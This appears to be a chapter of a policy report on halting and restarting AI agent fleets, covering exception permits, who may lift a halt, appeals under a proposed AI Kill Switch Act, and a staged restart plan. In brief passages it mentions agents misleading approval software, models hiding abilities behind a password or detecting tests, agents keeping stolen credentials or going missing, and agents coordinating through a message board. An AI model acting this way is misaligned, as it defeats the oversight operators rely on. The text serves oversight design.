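### Who decides whether a reason is good enough

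Under radio silence, the operator on the spot judges whether breaking silence is justified. A halted agent may itself be under suspicion, so it can ask for a permit but shouldn't grant it.

Even a request for an exception needs care, because the agent writes the reason. Priya had a phone call from a driver standing next to the van. If her only evidence had been a message from the delivery agent that some vaccine was getting warm, she would have needed to check it before acting. The wholesaler's manager took a greater risk by letting the payment agent cancel its own duplicate payment. Someone at the bank could have cancelled it, or the manager could have done so using the company's login.

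A company can list exceptions before any halt occurs, as commanders do before electronic silence. This is fast and works when no manager is available. The best exceptions cover work already under way that will soon end by itself. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, Perez notes, the order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". No airline could use this exception to justify another take-off, and within hours it no longer applied to any aircraft. The passenger alarm on British trains works similarly. It applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations the driver may carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

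A list of exceptions written in advance will always leave something out, but wording it more broadly to cover the gaps could exempt most of the fleet from the halt. Priya's company might allow "any action needed to supply medicines", which describes nearly everything a medicines supplier does. If 32 of the 40 agents handle orders, stock, routes or invoices, the halt would stop only the other eight, and the ordering agent that caused the trouble would keep running.

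Human approval works better for unforeseen cases, because a person can recognise that warming vaccine is urgent even if nobody put it on a list. But people are slow, and they make predictable mistakes. If 5% of a fleet of 1,200 agents asked for a permit and each request took three minutes to assess, one manager would need three hours. Perez describes research finding that people who supervise automated systems tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when they rarely have to act. Some make the opposite error and overrule it when it is right. Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that the policies made the use of algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people can't perform.

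Familiar problems can also mislead a trained observer. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room. Staff blamed a common problem with condensed liquid in the pipes, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical that killed four workers. A manager who has just approved 59 genuine requests could easily assume the sixtieth is genuine too.

Separate software can handle 60 requests in seconds and is good at checking facts, such as whether the consignment exists, what the van's thermometer reads and whether the hospital has already received a notice. An agent can't persuade software that follows fixed rules to make an exception, but such software can apply only the exceptions someone has written, including any that are too broad. If the approval software is an AI model, it can weigh an unfamiliar reason, but the agent's request may mislead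 it. Using the same model for the agent and the approval software would be particularly unwise, since they might share the same fault. There don't seem to be any published figures on how often software wrongly approves an exception to a halt.

Attackers may also target the approval software first. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that should bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

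These methods work better together than alone. Software can check every request, reject those with false details, and approve those on a short list of actions with a known, safe ending. A person should decide the rest, preferably using some evidence that didn't come from the agent. California's refinery rules similarly let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard and give the qualified operator in charge the authority to order it.

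Managers should also keep count of the permits in force. If 15 of Priya's 40 agents were acting under permits at the same time, she would be controlling much of the fleet manually and approving actions faster than she could consider them. She would do better to find out which agents could have caused the fault and limit the halt to those.

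## Who may lift a halt and how agents restart

A permit lets one agent act during a halt, but eventually someone with the authority to do so must lift the halt for the rest. On the radio this takes a short message, SEELONCE FEENEE at sea or SILENCE LIFTED on a military net, and operators then resume normal traffic. Halted agents need a careful restart because they come back to a backlog of tasks, expired logins and facts that changed while they were stopped.

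### Three rules for lifting a halt

In the British Army, only the headquarters that imposed radio silence can authorise its end. A company or legislature could apply the same rule to AI agents, let any competent authority lift a halt, or make every halt expire at a set time.

| Who or what ends the halt | The imposing body is unreachable | Two bodies have imposed halts | The operator loses money every hour |
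|---|---|---|---|
| Only the body that imposed it | Agents stay halted even after the danger ends | Agents restart once both bodies have lifted their halts | The operator must persuade a body that may bear none of the cost |
| Any competent authority | Another authority can lift the halt | One body can end a halt without knowing the reason for it | The operator can try one authority after another |
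| Automatic expiry | The halt ends on time, whether or not it is safe | Agents restart when the later halt expires | The operator knows the longest wait, but may sit it out instead of fixing the fault |

The strongest argument against letting any authority lift any halt is that two halts may be in force for different reasons. Suppose a cybersecurity agency halts a bank's agents because of a break-in, and a financial regulator halts them because they are paying the wrong accounts. The regulator can judge whether the payments are fixed, but if it could lift both halts, the agents might restart with the intruder still in the bank's systems. Software can prevent this by keeping a list of the halts in force and running an agent only when the list is empty. Each body, or a deputy it named beforehand, can remove only its own entry.

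Letting the operator alone decide when to restart is risky because the operator loses money every hour its agents are halted. Suppose a company loses $20,000 an hour, and ten more hours of testing, at a cost of $200,000, would show whether a fault remains. If there is a 5% chance that the fault remains and would do $10 million of harm, restarting now has an expected cost of $500,000, so the company should wait. But if $9 million of that harm would fall on other people, the company's own expected cost is only $50,000, and it can expect to save money by restarting.

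Automatic expiry suits legal orders better than it suits software. When a government's order expires, the company should be free to restart its agents, but they should stay halted until the company restarts them. A sensible arrangement is for the body that imposed the halt to lift it, for a named deputy to act if that body cannot, and for the legal order to expire unless someone renews it with current evidence.

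### Appeals under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before U.S. Congress, has detailed rules for challenging an order to halt. If the Secretary of Homeland Security issued an order at noon on 1 March, the timetable would be as follows:

- By noon on 3 March, 48 hours later, the company may petition the Secretary to reconsider. The petition does not suspend the order.
- Within five days of the petition, so by 8 March at the latest, the Secretary must decide. If no decision comes, the petition has failed.
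- By 30 April, 60 days after the order, the company may ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it.

Treating silence as refusal keeps a dangerous system halted when officials are slow. But a company can then wait a week and receive no reasons, which would make it harder to know what to fix. The 48-hour deadline is also tight, because engineers would spend those two days carrying out the order and finding out what had happened. A company that missed the deadline could apparently still go to court, since the bill does not require a company to petition first. The court has no deadline for its decision.

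Only the company that received the order may use these procedures. A hospital that relied on the halted model could not petition the Secretary, even if it had better evidence than the developer of the harm the halt was causing.

The larger gap is that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming, as Perez points out. The Secretary could presumably withdraw an order at any time, but would have no duty to reconsider it after refusing a petition. If the company finished its repairs on day 70, both deadlines would have passed, because they run from the date of the order. The company would then have to rely on the Secretary's willingness to reconsider.

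Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. The Clean Air Act provides a precedent by limiting the environmental regulator's own emergency orders to 60 days. But officials would have to keep justifying each order, and a missed deadline could end an order while the danger remained.

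### The Boeing 737 MAX and proof of a fix

Aviation regulators have already imposed a long halt and lifted it based on evidence. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes, because it had information suggesting a shared cause. The order had no end date, and the FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, after 616 days.

The two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators traced them to flight software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly push the nose down if that sensor failed, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) set these conditions for returning an existing aircraft to service:

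- new flight software that needs both sensors to activate MCAS, and disables it for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time;
- new display software that warns pilots when the sensors disagree;
- better separation of certain wiring;
- revised procedures for the crew;
- a test of the sensor system and a readiness flight.

Pilots also had to complete new training. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the work behind these conditions, including software audits, certification flights and workload tests with crews from four airlines. The FAA had approved the original design and was partly judging its own earlier work, so it commissioned an advisory board of experts, including some from NASA and the US Air Force, who had no part in the original certification. The FAA dealt with all the board's recommendations on the aircraft's return before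 lifting the grounding. A developer that wants to restart its own model has a similar conflict of interest, and outside reviewers would help there too.

Lifting the grounding did not clear every aircraft to fly. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) released them in three groups:

- The order ended immediately for aircraft that had yet to receive their certificates. FAA staff still had to review each newly built one in person.
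- It also ended immediately for foreign aircraft in American airspace, but the FAA could restrict any whose home authority did not require an equivalent fix.
- For the existing American fleet, the order ended two days later, when a directive took effect that kept each aircraft on the ground until its operator had made the changes.

The FAA replaced one ban on the whole fleet with a check on each aircraft. Anthropic's models also returned in stages in 2026. A company could likewise end the general halt on its agents but check that each harness has the repaired software before letting it run.

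The FAA ended the grounding while Ethiopia's inquiry into the second crash was still open. This was reasonable because engineers knew what the fault was and could test whether they had fixed it. Agents may need a longer investigation because they can leave behind programs and stolen credentials that still work after engineers fix the original fault.

It is also harder to prove that a model is fixed than to prove it of flight software, where an engineer can feed in a false sensor reading and watch the result. Perez describes experiments in which models often suspected that they were being tested, and one in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless it received a secret password. A repaired model that behaves well in a test might therefore still misbehave at work. The evidence is stronger when the fix is in the harness. If the wholesaler adds a rule that rejects any price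 below cost, staff can test it without relying on the model's behavior, by submitting such a price and seeing whether the harness blocks it.

The 737 MAX was also under several overlapping halts. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, had grounded it a day before the FAA did. EASA ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions, and lifted its order through *Safety Directive 2021-01* (2021) on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. During those ten weeks, an airline could legally fly a repaired aircraft between two American cities but not to Dublin.

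Even EASA's decision did not reopen all of Europe to the aircraft, because some member states still had their own bans. Ireland's regulator, IAA (2021), accepted EASA's review and allowed aircraft that met the requirements into Irish airspace the same day. Aviation Week's *Global Regulatory Update, Jan. 31-Feb. 6, 2021* (2021) reports that Britain also lifted its ban that day, subject to close oversight. China had not yet cleared the aircraft.

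The arrangement was slow, but no regulator could cancel another's halt. It works for aircraft because each flight has a known route. An agent may use servers in three countries during one task, so its operator would often have to wait for all three governments to lift their halts.

### The 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium

A court can also end a halt by finding fault with the order, even if nobody has shown that the danger is over. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a major oil spill. On 28 May, the US Department of the Interior suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The order stopped work on 33 wells and blocked new permits in water deeper than 500 feet.

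The Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013) recounts the legal challenge that followed. Hornbeck, which supplied vessels to the drillers, sued along with about 40 other companies. On 22 June, a district court blocked the moratorium because the department had probably not justified it properly. According to Perez, the court objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department's safety report also cited a review by seven experts, but five of them had never reviewed or agreed to the six-month moratorium.

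The Secretary of the Interior announced the same day that he would issue a new order. The department told the operators of the 33 wells that the moratorium no longer had legal effect, but six days after the ruling, an official told the industry to expect a second one. One company's lawyer took this as a signal not to spend money on resuming. On 12 July, the department replaced the moratorium with another that was the same "in scope and substance", but this time it gave fuller reasons and more evidence. It lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, a few weeks early.

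The district court later held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt ruling in 2013. It found that the department had set out to avoid the effect of the injunction, but that the injunction covered only the May order and did not forbid a new one.

For 20 days, the companies were legally free to drill but had good reason not to start. Restarting agents is much cheaper than moving a rig, so a company that won a similar ruling might restart its agents within hours. If the government reissued its order a few days later, the agents would have to stop again with new work half done. A court could reduce this risk by waiting a few days before its ruling took effect, so the government could either give better reasons for the halt or let it end.

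Long halts can also do damage that lifting them doesn't repair. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf, that two drillers later went bankrupt, and that one study estimated the coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. The spill itself probably caused some of this, but such losses explain why operators fight over an order's end date and why a vague promise to lift it "when safe" is of little use to them.

### A procedure for restarting agents

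After an authorized person lifts the halt, the operator still has to restart the agents. The five steps below are a proposal, and the figures that follow are invented.

1. **Account for every agent.** Staff compare the register with what is actually running, as a control station might make a radio check. If they can't find an agent, they block its access before restarting the others.
2. **Discard outdated tasks.** During the halt, staff may have answered a customer or ordered stock by phone. The harness should drop tasks that someone has already done and fetch new data for those that depend on old prices or stock levels.
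3. **Restore credentials.** Agents should get new passwords and keys, because a missing agent may have kept copies of the old ones. They can start with permission to read files and get permission to make payments later.
4. **Release the agents in batches.** Each batch should include agents of every type. If the first contains only email agents, a fault in the pricing agents will stay hidden.
5. **Halt again on a set signal.** Before the first batch starts, staff choose a signal, such as ten mistakes or a single price below cost. The software then halts every agent without waiting for a meeting. The next batch should start only after someone has confirmed that the last one is working properly, not just because ten minutes have passed.

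Suppose 1,200 agents each have 50 waiting tasks, 60,000 in total. Each task takes 12 seconds, so an agent clears its backlog in ten minutes if the services it uses can keep up. The operator can release all the agents at once or in twenty batches of 60, ten minutes apart. Suppose the repair has failed and the agents get one task in 100 wrong. The tenth mistake triggers a new halt, which takes two minutes to stop all the agents.

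| | All at once | Twenty batches |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks released together | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 6,000 | 300 |
| Wait before the last agents start | None | 190 minutes |
| Time to clear the backlog if all goes well | 10 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Average time until the tenth mistake | 10 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Average number of mistakes before the new halt stops everyone | 130 | 16 |

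When all the agents start together, they make the tenth mistake sooner, but they complete another 12,000 tasks while the halt takes effect, compared with 600 for a batch of 60 agents.

Services may also be unable to keep up. If every task needs a payment service that can handle 1,000 a minute, a restart that releases all the agents at once takes at least an hour, and each task takes about 72 seconds instead of 12. If the harness times out after 30 seconds and resends the request, the duplicates make the overload worse.

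The payment service could serve 200 agents at a time without a queue, so six batches would clear the backlog in an hour. Using twenty smaller batches adds 140 minutes, mainly to give staff more time to notice a fault. A reasonable compromise is to release 60 agents, then 140, then 200 at a time, which takes 70 minutes. The operator should go a little slower if new tasks are also arriving.

Small batches often miss rare faults. If agents get one task in 10,000 wrong, there is only a 26% chance that the first 3,000 tasks will include a mistake. Other faults appear only when many agents are running. A batch of 60 might never have built a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used. Staff should therefore keep the signal for a new halt active for days after the last batch starts, and watch the full fleet at least as closely as they watched the first 60 agents.
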